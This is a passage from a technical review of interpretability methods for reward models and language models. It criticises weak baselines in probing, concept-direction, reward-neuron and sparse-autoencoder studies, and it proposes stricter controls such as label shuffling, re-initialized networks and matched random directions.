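In Version 1's swap check, Kirin reversed 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. This check could not reveal the bias, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Testing in random order would also have hidden the bias, because the result would have been 57.1%, well below what the evaluator could do.

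The bias also gave a false picture of training. Accuracy seemed to peak at 95.2% after the second pass over the data and fall to 62.4% by the fifth, and version 1 credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping training at the right moment. These changes came from a rise and fall in the preference for the first reply. With both orders scored, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.3% and never fell.

The linear probes had a different problem, which was that many of their test rows were exact negatives of training rows. Kirin had made two rows from each pair of replies, the difference between the replies' activations and the same difference with its sign reversed, and then split the rows at random into training and test sets. A linear probe without an intercept gives a negated input the negated score, so once it fits one row from a pair, it also gets the other right. Version 1's figure came from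 only 1,000 examples, and a probe with 2,048 weights can fit almost any labels on so few.

For the single-reply probe, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The two replies in a pair follow the same conversation, so their activations are similar, but their labels are opposite. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, so it was right only 21.75% of the time. Version 1 presented this low accuracy as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies.

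Leaks like these would raise or lower accuracy on a random network just as they did on Ouro. Shuffling the labels can expose the leak from mirrored rows, but only if a single coin flip sets the labels for both rows of a pair. The probe will then still score far above 50% on the test rows. If each row gets its own coin flip, the two rows of a pair will contradict each other half the time, accuracy will fall to 50%, and the researcher will miss the flaw in the split.

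Version 2 fixed the split but introduced a fault that lowered accuracy. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, although the two texts in a pair differ only in the final reply. In 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, this removed all the text that differed, and in another 34 the texts were already identical. The probe gave both texts in each of these 649 pairs the same score, and the scoring rule counted every tie as an error. Accuracy was 56.5% on all 8,000 pairs and 61.5% on the other 7,351.

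### Why the difference probe and the single-reply probe are the same reader

Version 1's claim about comparisons rested on the large gap between its two linear probes. But a linear probe on a difference can always be rewritten as two separate scores:

w·(h_chosen − h_rejected) = w·h_chosen − w·h_rejected

The probe on the right scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other, just as the single-reply probe does when it ranks a pair. The two differ only in how they are trained. When Kirin used both to rank the same pairs, they scored 61.5% and 60.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The single-reply probe does worse when it labels one reply at a time (54.9%), probably because its score also reflects the conversation, an effect that mostly cancels when it subtracts the scores of two replies from the same conversation.

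The difference probe is also a linear reward head on a frozen backbone, trained to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on large weights. Its accuracy therefore shows how good a reward model Ouro could become if only the head were trained.

Kirin needed nonlinear probes to test whether comparing replies helps. A small network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%, and one that took both together as input reached 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so it remains unclear whether comparing replies helps.

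### What the corrected probe shows

Simple rules don't explain the 61.5%. Picking the longer reply is right 51.8% of the time, and a regression on length and the size of the activations reaches 52.9%. Kirin points out that the probe may still use length in less direct ways, and that only a test on pairs matched for length would reveal this.

Kirin also compared three variants of the model using version 2's procedure. The difference probe scored 55.5% on the base model, 56.5% on Ouro-Thinking and 57.0% on Ouro-RLTT, a variant trained further with reinforcement learning. Only the 1.5-point difference between Ouro-RLTT and the base model was distinguishable from zero.

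Because the 649 ties count as errors, a probe that guessed on the remaining pairs would score 45.9%, not 50%, so these figures are further above guessing than they look. The base model scores 9.6 points above guessing and Ouro-RLTT scores 11.1, so the base model accounts for about 86% of Ouro-RLTT's margin. None of the three models is a reward model, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training on preference pairs, but it does show that most of what this probe reads was there before the later training.

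The base model's share could still come from the words alone. Kirin did not test a re-initialized Ouro or run a control task, and says the length and size rules are not control tasks. Galatolo and Beloucif probed pretrained models on the same dataset, also without comparing them to a random network. If a random Ouro scored 58% on these pairs, little of the 61.5% would be evidence of anything the model had learned.

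### Labels built into the contrast

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) used probes to test whether language models had learned the feedback they were trained on. The models had between 70 million and 2 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on three tasks. In one, the reward was the sum of a text's word ratings in VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). In the other two, the models learned from pairs of responses, with the more helpful and harmless response preferred in one task and the more toxic response preferred in the other.

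The probes didn't learn from this feedback directly. Marks and colleagues wrote sets of three texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". From the activations a, they computed the labels

y(great) = +‖a(great) − a(okay)‖

y(awful) = −‖a(awful) − a(okay)‖

A distance can't be negative, so the sign of each label depends only on which text the researchers chose as the positive one. On the two preference tasks, the probes had to predict only that sign, and they were right 99.80% to 100% of the time. The activations therefore distinguish texts the researchers had rewritten to be benign from those they had rewritten to be harmful. The same would probably be true of any network that represents different words differently, whether or not it had learned from feedback. In one of the models, a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the probe's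 inputs and separated the two classes.

The sentiment task was harder because the probes had to predict an amount. Marks and colleagues compared the predictions with the VADER ratings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, which means 54.7% of pairs were in the right order. It was 0.042 and 0.023 for the other two models, and neither value was distinguishable from zero.

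Such a low figure is also hard to reconcile with the Pythia-160m probe's accuracy on signs, which was 82.4% for positive words and 90.6% for negative ones. A positive-negative pair is ranked correctly whenever both signs are right, so the probe must have ranked at least 74.7% of these pairs correctly, the product of the two accuracies. If there were equal numbers of positive and negative words, and the order within each group were random, tau would be at least 0.25. The ranking may have used a different set of words or a very unbalanced one.

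As a baseline, the study used an unfitted linear regression with random weights, which had a tau of −0.037. This rules out random readouts of the trained model as the source of the correlation. It doesn't answer the question of whether fine-tuning put the feedback in the model, because both the network and the probe learn in such an experiment and this baseline removes only the probe's learning.

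Hewitt and Liang's results show how misleading it can be to compare a fitted probe with an unfitted one. A linear probe with random weights would pick the right one of 45 part-of-speech tags about 2% of the time on average, while a fitted probe on their untrained network reached 96.3%. By that comparison, a network that had never learned from context would appear to have learned nearly everything about parts of speech.

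Comparing the probe with one fitted to the same model before fine-tuning would answer the question, if both used the same texts and the same way of computing labels. "Great" and "awful" already have different activations in the model before fine-tuning, so the second probe might do equally well. The paper's appendices don't include this test or one on a random model.

The closest comparison in the appendices counts the sparse autoencoder features that seem to represent film opinions in Pythia-70m, before and after it was fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. GPT-4 described 50 features from each model, and its descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 features of the fine-tuned model and 13 of the base model. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, by a standard two-proportion test. Marks and colleagues doubt that 13 of the 50 base model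 features really represent film opinions, and suspect that the descriptions reflect the film reviews used as input.

### MRMBench and the level of guessing

*Probing Preference Representations* introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that trains a linear classifier on a reward model's final activation for each of six qualities. In the easier version, the classifier decides, for instance, whether a response is harmful or harmless. Among the backbones reported for comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 75.2% over the six tasks, while four reward models named after Llama 3.1 8B average between 77.9% and 80.6%. The paper concludes that reward models capture human preferences effectively, but it reports no results for a random backbone or for shuffled labels.

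The accuracy expected from guessing is also missing, though the results contain strong hints about it. Two reward models built on different backbones, RM-Gemma-2B and one based on OpenLLaMA, have almost identical accuracies on all six tasks, as they would if both classifiers ignored the text and always gave the most common answer. RM-Gemma-2B's harmlessness scores, 54.5% in the easier version and 45.5% in the harder one, add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the classifier always answered "harmful" in one version and "harmless" in the other.

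The table uses these accuracies as the chance level, which is inferred rather than reported in the paper. URM-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average of any reward model in the easier version.

| Task | Apparent level of guessing | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | URM-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 80.4 | 87.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.4 | 75.6 |
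| Coherence | 72.6 | 67.0 | 72.6 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| Average | 74.4 | 75.2 | 80.6 |

On coherence, complexity and verbosity, the best reward model does no better than guessing, and it beats the backbone only because the backbone's classifier does worse than guessing. Harmlessness is the only task on which both score well above guessing. The four Llama 3.1 reward models score 86.5% to 90.9% on it, and the backbone accounts for 71% to 81% of their advantage over guessing. The remaining 6 to 10 points are the benchmark's best evidence that reward-model training added something.

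The uneven classes come from the source data. Five of the six tasks use HelpSteer, a set of responses with human ratings from 0 to 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that HelpSteer's average rating was 3.30 for coherence and 1.44 for complexity, so most responses fall on one side of any cutoff. Ratings for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85, so a classifier for one can succeed largely by detecting the other.

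The classifiers may also have had too little training. Each made one pass over its data in batches of 128, or 77 to 115 updates, at a learning rate of at most 0.00005. A classifier whose weights barely change from their starting values may do better on a network with larger activations, since small weights then have more effect. Differences between a backbone and a reward model could therefore partly reflect the scale of their activations.

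It is also unclear whether the backbones were trained on preference data. The appendix says they were not, but the main text says the baselines were trained as reward models on such data. Several are chat models, which have usually had some preference training. The gap is much wider for Gemma 2 27B, where the backbone scores 67.5% and three reward models score 78.2% to 78.9%. However, this backbone was only pretrained, and the reward models may have started from the chat version.

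In a separate experiment, the researchers trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs and used each to train a chatbot. Scores on the harder version of MRMBench correlated at more than 0.8 with the chatbots' win rates on every quality. The benchmark may therefore be useful for choosing a reward model. But both the scores and the win rates could rise with the amount of training data, so the correlation doesn't show that the classifiers read the preferences the reward model uses.

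### The order of checks

Faults in the data or the scoring affect every network a researcher probes, so it makes sense to check for them before comparing networks. The first four checks below need only stored activations, and the last two each need one more pass over the data.

1. Swap the two responses in every pair and score both orders. A reader that scores each response separately will pass automatically. For any other reader, report the accuracy of the content part and count exact ties as half right. A large number of ties suggests that truncation has removed the text that differs.

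2. Split the data by pair, or by prompt if several pairs share one, and count how many pairs or prompts appear on both sides. The count should be zero.

3. Apply the length rule and the most-common-answer rule to the same test data. If the longer response wins 60% of the time and the probe scores 62%, repeat the test on pairs of nearly equal length.

4. Shuffle the labels, flipping each pair as a unit, and fit the probe again. This leaves the reward model as it is, unlike a label-shuffled model, which requires new training. With 8,000 test pairs, accuracy should fall between 48.9% and 51.1% in about 95% of shuffles. A result well outside that range points to a leak.

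5. Fit the same kind of probe to the exact base model and compare the two on the same pairs. Kirin's interval for the difference between Ouro-RLTT and the base model was about 2 points wide with 8,000 pairs, so a gain of half a point would need a much larger test set.

6. Fit it to re-initialized models, some with random weights throughout and some with the trained word vectors. Choose the penalty on the probe's weights separately for each network, or rescale the activations first. Otherwise a network with small activations needs large weights, the penalty holds them down, and the random model looks worse than it is. If the gap to the random models is small, repeat the comparison with a tenth of the training pairs, since a probe with few examples has less chance to learn the task from the words.

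## Testing reward directions and reward neurons

Finding a concept direction is usually simpler than training a probe. Researchers average activations over contrasting texts and then examine how the resulting direction relates to the reward head. Claims about neurons concern single coordinates of the activations. In both cases, researchers usually compare against random directions or random coordinates, which is a very weak test.

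### From contrasting texts to a direction

Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from Skywork and ArmoRM. For a concept such as agreement, the software takes a set of prompts, each with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. It subtracts the second response's last-token activation from the first's, averages these differences over the prompts, and scales the average m to length 1:

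v = m / ‖m‖

Nadaf computed the cosine between v and w_r and also intervened on the activations, adding αv for six values of α between −2 and 2. The slope of a line fitted to the resulting changes in score is the change in reward per unit of the concept vector. The ratios in the table are calculated from Nadaf's figures.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
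|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

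Skywork's score rose along almost perfectly straight lines. Nadaf takes this as strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction, at least locally.

### What the slope adds to the cosine

Whether the slope is independent causal evidence depends on where in the network the vector is added. According to the appendix, the default is the final layer, and the function that reproduces the published results takes no layer argument. The slopes therefore almost certainly come from vectors added after the last transformer layer, where only the normalization step and the reward head remain.

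For a given text, normalization multiplies the activation by a factor k. Leaving aside its fixed weights and the slight change that the added vector makes to k, the effect on the score is

change in score = k · w_r·(αv) = α · k‖w_r‖ · cos(v, w_r)

The slope is the cosine times k‖w_r‖, which does not depend on the concept. In Skywork the six ratios of slope to cosine lie between 2.82 and 2.95, and the normalization weights could easily account for this spread. Given one slope and the six cosines, the other five slopes can be predicted to within about 5%. The lines would be straight for any vector of this length, including a random one, and for any reward head, including an untrained one.

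ArmoRM's ratios vary by a factor of two, probably because Nadaf computed the cosines with the averaged score direction. ArmoRM's slopes are about a hundred times smaller than Skywork's, mostly because its scores are also about a hundred times smaller. One unit of the helpfulness vector moves Skywork's score by 13% of the average score difference between the two responses in a helpfulness pair, and ArmoRM's by about 10%.

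Adding the vector at layer 16 instead would be a real test, because sixteen layers would then process the change before it reaches the head. The slope could differ from the one predicted from the cosine, and the response might not be linear, so a straight line would be informative.

### Why random directions are too easy to beat

In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. Both models have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016. Skywork's cosine of 0.340 for agreement is therefore 22 standard deviations from zero, and ArmoRM's 0.080 is five. Even the smallest of the twelve cosines, 0.047, is three standard deviations from zero. Every concept passes this test in both models, so we can't use it to identify which concepts matter.

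The standard is too low because concept directions aren't drawn evenly from all 4,096 dimensions. They are averages of differences between activations, and activations vary far more along some directions than along others. If λ_i is the variance of these differences along the i-th principal direction, and c_i is the cosine between that direction and w_r, then a direction drawn from the same distribution has a cosine with w_r whose standard deviation is roughly

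√( Σ λ_i c_i² / Σ λ_i )

With equal variances this reduces to 1/64. If instead one principal direction holds 10% of the variance, the rest is spread evenly, and w_r has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction, the standard deviation is 0.16, ten times as large. A cosine of 0.34 is then about two standard deviations from zero, and a cosine of 0.08 is half a standard deviation from zero. The 10% and the 0.5 are invented, but the attention-head measurements described earlier, where unrelated vectors had a cosine of 0.198, show that such shared directions exist.

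There is also a good reason to expect w_r to lie partly along them. Under plain gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair changes the head by

change in w_r = η · sigmoid(−gap) · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate and gap is the current score difference. A trained head is therefore its random start plus a weighted sum of activation differences. (Developers mostly use optimizers that rescale each coordinate, so this holds only approximately.) A concept direction is a sum of activation differences too. If most differences between responses share some component, the head and the concept direction can both pick it up, whatever the concept is.

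### Confidence and hedging

The table contains a hint that something like this happened. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so a reward model that rewards one should penalize the other. But in Skywork both have a positive cosine with w_r (0.261 and 0.245), as do the other four concepts.

The two directions can be split into a common part, half their sum, and an opposing part, half their difference. Projected onto the unit vector along w_r, the common part gives 0.253 and the opposing part 0.008, so almost all of the apparent preference for confidence applies equally to hedging. To test whether Skywork prefers confident to hedged answers, a researcher could use the full difference between the two directions. If the cosine between them is 0.5, their difference has a cosine of 0.016 with w_r, which is one standard deviation even by the easy standard. Nadaf doesn't report the cosine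 between the two directions, but it would have to be very high to change this conclusion.

The contrasting texts may explain this. If the responses written to show a concept are also longer or more carefully worded than the others, all six directions will partly encode length or careful wording. Alternatively, Skywork may actually score both confident and hedged answers higher than flat ones.

Nadaf also tested the model's behaviour by comparing its scores for pairs of responses meant to differ in only one respect, and the results give more reason for doubt. Skywork scored the longer, more confident and more flattering versions lower, although the directions for verbosity, confidence and agreement all point towards higher reward. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement but penalizes flattery, which could explain the result for flattery but not those for length and confidence.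 The tests used only two or three pairs each, so they can't show that the directions are wrong. Testing a few dozen pairs per concept would settle whether they are, and would be easy to run.

The directions for the four categories of preference pairs also overlap, with cosines between 0.534 and 0.917 in Skywork and between 0.341 and 0.954 in ArmoRM. Some overlap is expected, since the software computes the direction for every category by subtracting a rejected response from a preferred one. But because the directions overlap, one category's cosine with w_r can't count as evidence separate from the others.

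### Better comparisons for a direction

The simplest improvement is to shuffle the contrasts. For each pair of texts, the researcher flips a coin to decide which one counts as showing the concept, then averages the differences again. The result is a direction made from the same activations but with no consistent meaning. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of coin flips. The set that matches the real labels and its exact opposite give the same absolute cosine, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 0.06 for five pairs and 0.001 for eleven.

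Shuffling also removes anything else that the positive texts have in common, such as greater length. A direction that beats its shuffled versions therefore shows that the two groups of texts differ in a way that affects the head's output, but not that the difference is the named concept. To test that, the researcher needs contrasts that no one expects to affect the reward, such as present against past tense or British against American spelling, written in the same way by the same people. If the spelling direction has a cosine of 0.25 with Skywork's w_r, the 0.261 for confidence is very weak evidence that the head responds to confidence itself.

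Researchers can use random directions matched to the covariance of the activations to test a different explanation, that the concept lies along directions where all responses vary. To build each one without the full covariance matrix, they take the stored activation differences for a large set of response pairs, multiply each difference by its own random number from a normal distribution, add the results, and scale the sum to length 1. A thousand such directions take seconds to compute and give the spread that the formula above describes.

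The random-head model is of limited use for cosines because an untrained head points in a random direction, which only reproduces the easy standard of 1/64. But it can show how the concepts' cosines vary together. If six directions were at right angles, all six cosines would have the same sign for about 3% of random heads. If each pair of directions had a cosine of 0.5, this would happen for 29% (calculated from the normal distribution). Six positive signs are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent results.

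A label-shuffled model may not help much either, because after a single pass its head is still close to its random start. A stricter option that uses less compute is to train many heads on stored activations, each with labels from an arbitrary but consistent rule, like the random word values suggested earlier as a control task for probes. These heads move towards the dominant directions just as a real one does, but they learn nothing about what people prefer. If Skywork's head has a larger cosine with the agreement direction than nearly all of them, its alignment with that direction needs an explanation.

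For steering at earlier layers, the random-head model is useful again, because the backbone may amplify some vectors and damp others before they reach any head. The comparison should also include the exact model that preference training started from. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) combines the two kinds of control for a direction linked to good and bad outcomes in Qwen3-4B, a language model. The study removed the direction before three of the network's blocks, both in the original model and after one run of reinforcement learning on mazes. Removal reduced the measured effect by 1.8% in the original model, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 19.3% in the trained model. The effect before removal was only about half as large in the trained model, which raises the percentage, but the absolute reduction was also five times greater, at 0.0217 against 0.0042.

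The second control was to remove random directions. In the trained model, removing the real direction had a larger effect than removing random ones, by 0.0217 (95% interval 0.0114 to 0.0324). In the original model, the interval for this difference started at zero. This is good evidence that the training strengthened the direction's influence, although it comes from a single run and the training signal was success in mazes, not human preference.

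### Neurons in reward models

A claim about a neuron is a claim about a direction along a single coordinate, and researchers usually test it by setting that coordinate to zero. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) did this in three reward models, trained on single objectives or a mixture. It zeroed the neurons whose activation magnitudes differed most from those in the corresponding base reward model. This changed performance more than zeroing randomly chosen neurons did, in all three models and for different numbers of neurons.

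Choosing neurons by how much they changed from a base model is a sensible start, because it excludes neurons that training didn't affect. But the neurons that changed most probably tend to have large activations, and zeroing a large activation disturbs the network more than zeroing a small one. A control set with the same distribution of activation sizes would account for this, which a random set doesn't. Comparing against a reward model trained on shuffled labels would show whether training on arbitrary labels produces equally influential neurons.

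A related experiment on a language model fine-tuned for mathematics with reinforcement learning shows how much difference a matched control can make. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo looked for features specific to the fine-tuned model. The features passed a check for reproducibility across random seeds. But when the researchers removed them in 100 paired trials, they could not detect an effect on the task beyond that of a random control matched for magnitude.

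### Value neurons in language models

In the best-known claim of this kind, which is about language models, the reward is a correct answer instead of a human choice. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partly written solution as the probability that the model will reach the right answer. They trained a small network to predict this value from the activations of one layer, and ranked the layer's coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting them to the network's hidden units. The predictions were almost as accurate when they kept only the top 1% of coordinates, which they call value neurons.

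The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer (about 36 of 3,584 coordinates) to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of them. The table gives the percentage solved after each intervention.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
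|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

The next-token column comes from a probe of the same design trained to predict the next token instead of the reward. Wanda is a published method for choosing which parts of a network to prune. With 500 problems, the sampling error is about 2 points, so most of the small changes are noise. The effect of the value neurons is too large to be noise and far larger than that of any other set, though the Wanda set lowered the model's score by 27 points in layer 3.

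It is still unclear whether these coordinates matter because they carry reward information. Language models contain a few coordinates that almost everything depends on. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that masking the single most critical dimension, which was found without a reward probe, lowered the performance of Qwen-3-8B by 51.3% on average. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found a few "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. Removing neurons with large weights did some damage but did not cause the same collapse.

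A random 1% of coordinates will miss any particular critical coordinate 99 times out of 100. If the value probe selects such a coordinate, for whatever reason, zeroing the value neurons will do far more damage than zeroing the random control. Zeroing the 36 coordinates one at a time would show whether the damage comes from one or two of them or from the group.

Xu and colleagues raise a version of this problem. They warn that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have large activations, and that probes trained on different sets of solutions may not select the same neurons. The overlap is plausible because the value probe takes raw activations as input, and a coordinate's scale can affect the weights it receives. They normalized each coordinate before training a second probe, described below, and doing the same for the value probe would be an easy way to check for this.

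They also ran four controls in layer 2, using coordinates or weights that earlier work had identified as unusual. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the results on two tests of factual recall, PopQA and EntityQuestions.

| Removed in layer 2 | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC | PopQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | −38.2 | −40.2 | −16.0 | +3.6 | −3.0 |
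| Rogue dimensions | −9.4 | −11.4 | −2.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Attention sink | −2.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Super weights | −0.6 | −1.8 | −1.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Massive activations | +0.8 | −1.4 | +0.8 | not tested | not tested |

The result for massive activations counts against the simplest version of the size explanation, at least in layer 2. The paper has no such control for layer 5, where zeroing the value neurons did the most damage, and its appendix doesn't give how many coordinates each control removed. Critical coordinates also don't have to be the ones with the largest activations. In *Supernodes and Halos* (2026), the channels that mattered most to a language model's loss overlapped only weakly with those with the strongest activations. Replacing these critical channels with their average values, which is gentler than zeroing them, was still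 catastrophic, while doing the same to random channels had a negligible effect.

The model could still recall facts after the value neurons were removed, so it was not simply broken. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward. But a general disturbance could also harm mathematics more than factual recall, because solving a mathematics problem takes hundreds of tokens and naming a capital city takes a few. If the disturbance spoils 1% of steps, a 10-step answer has a 90% chance of containing no spoiled step, and a 300-step solution has a 5% chance. Zeroing the rogue dimensions, which no reward probe selected, lowers scores on the three reasoning tests in the same order as zeroing the value neurons, with the largest drop on GSM8K and the smallest on ARC. Testing the model on PopQA with the rogue dimensions zeroed, or with enough of them zeroed to lower MATH500 by 38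 points, would show whether sparing factual recall is specific to value neurons.

The next-token probe is the paper's closest control to a proper null, and its neurons overlap with the value neurons barely more than expected by chance (0.7% against 0.5%). This is evidence that which neurons rank highest in the value probe depends on its training target. But zeroing the next-token probe's neurons did not hurt the model, even though the model's task is to predict the next token. That suggests the probe failed to find important neurons, in which case it is little better as a control than another random set. A value probe trained with the rewards shuffled among the questions would keep the same objective, scale and training procedure. If zeroing its top 1% of neurons did as much damage as zeroing the original value neurons, the effect would not depend on the reward labels.

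### Before reinforcement learning, and without it

Xu and colleagues also compared value neurons in the base model and in two models that other developers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For the top 1% of neurons, the base model's overlap with the two trained models was 0.283 and 0.290, or about 16 of 36 neurons in common. The two trained models overlapped slightly less with each other, at 0.236. Choosing neurons uniformly at random gives an overlap of 0.005. Reinforcement learning therefore did not create most of this structure, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

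Selecting coordinates uniformly at random is again too easy a comparison. Fine-tuning leaves much of a network unchanged, so coordinates with large activations in the base model are likely to have large activations in its descendants. Any procedure that favours large activations would therefore select many of the same coordinates in each model. The expected overlap should be calculated from random sets of coordinates with matching activation sizes.

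The information in value neurons may also be quite simple. Xu and colleagues used them to predict, before the model starts writing, whether it will answer correctly. They report the AUC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong. Across four models and two tests, the AUC averaged 0.67 for value neurons and 0.62 for question length. For the smallest Qwen model, question length did better on both tests. The 0.67 is also higher because it uses the best pruning level in each case. A few dozen coordinates of a re-initialized network might well encode question length, so running the same pruning on such a network would show how much of the stable AUC requires training.

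A second probe predicts changes in value from one paragraph of a solution to the next. The coordinates it relies on are the "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. The probe's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.281 with the estimated changes, using the best of four thresholds for excluding small changes. Plots of coordinate 1517 in layer 5 show peaks at unexpected progress and troughs at mistakes.

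Searching through many coordinates easily turns up plots like these. If a solution has ten paragraphs and a coordinate is equally likely to peak in each, it will peak in the right place in four solutions once in 10,000 times. If the coordinates behaved independently, a layer with 5,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one such coordinate by luck. Number 1517 has further support because it was also among the top 50 on a second set of problems, and the normalization rules out a large average activation as the reason. In another experiment, zeroing the 20% of a layer classed as value neurons shifted its peaks, while zeroing a random 20% did not. That control has the same weakness as before, since the value neurons are known to include coordinates that disrupt the model's reasoning when zeroed.

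Xu and colleagues write in their conclusion that the interventions "confirm" a specific link between value neurons and reward, but they call the results preliminary when describing the experiments. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but they don't give its results, and it doesn't seem to be public.

### Causal explanations of random networks

Interventions test what the network does by changing an activation and observing the output. Whether they avoid the problems of attributions and probes depends on how much freedom the researcher has in choosing the intervention.

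*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm that the network might be following. For a reward model, it could be "check whether the answer is correct, check whether it is polite, and score it higher for each". The method then looks for a part of the activations that plays the role of one variable, such as correctness. To test a candidate, it replaces that part of the activations for a right answer with the same part from a wrong answer. If the network follows the algorithm, its score should change as though the answer had become wrong but stayed as polite as before. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted result.

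The candidate can also be a set of coordinates other than individual neurons. The search re-expresses the activations in new coordinates and uses gradient descent to find the ones that maximize the accuracy. This finds structure that is spread over many neurons, but the researcher is then fitting the explanation to the network, as with a probe.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiments with more flexible, non-linear maps between the activations and the algorithm's variables. They reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized networks. They also argue on theoretical grounds that causal abstraction, the framework behind the method, becomes vacuous if the map can take any form.

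A random network can pass because it usually keeps enough information to tell its inputs apart. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations, compute the variables itself, and after a swap construct whatever activations lead to the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm, while the network only encodes the input and produces the output. A probe that learns its task from the labels has the same problem, except that here the evidence looks causal.

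Restricting the map to linear functions gives it less freedom but requires an assumption about how the network stores information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that causal methods have another weakness. Large networks often contain several pathways that could each produce a behaviour alone, so incompatible explanations can all pass a causal test. The paper suggests using more varied interventions. Researchers studying a reward model should at least fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to a re-initialized model and to the base model with a random head, and report how much more accurate the reward model's map is than the other two.

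## Testing sparse autoencoder features in reward models

Researchers testing a direction or a neuron usually start with a concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead finds thousands of directions in a model's activations without labels, and researchers then work out what each one might represent. They may discover preferences nobody thought to look for, but with thousands of directions to interpret, they also have many chances to mistake something else for a preference.

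### How researchers score features

An SAE's encoder computes a strength f_i for each feature in an activation vector x, and most of these strengths are zero. Its decoder holds the feature directions d_i and rewrites x as

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

where b_dec is a constant vector. In the TopK design, which several reward-model studies use, the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

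The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always returning the average activation.

To find out what a feature means, researchers show a language model the texts on which the feature is most active and ask for a short description of the feature. They then give a language model this description and some new texts, and ask it to predict which of the new texts activate the feature. The explanation score is the accuracy of these predictions.

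Reward models allow one more measure. At the last layer, leaving normalization aside, the score splits into

r = w_r·b_dec + Σ f_i (w_r·d_i) + w_r·(x − x̂) + b

Nadaf's software computes w_r·d_i for every feature, without another pass through the model, and lists the features with the highest and lowest values. Any dictionary would produce such a list, even one made of random directions. Among 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 44 would have a cosine with w_r more than three standard deviations from zero, and the largest cosine would be around 0.064 (these figures are calculated, not measured).

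Nadaf notes that the error term leaves a small part of the reward variance unexplained. The size of that part has to be measured for each SAE, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, not the reward. If only 1% of the activation variance lay along w_r, an SAE could lose all of it and still have an explained variance of 0.99.

For an SAE at an earlier layer, the researcher has to remove or amplify the feature and recompute the score.

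### Features in transformers with random weights

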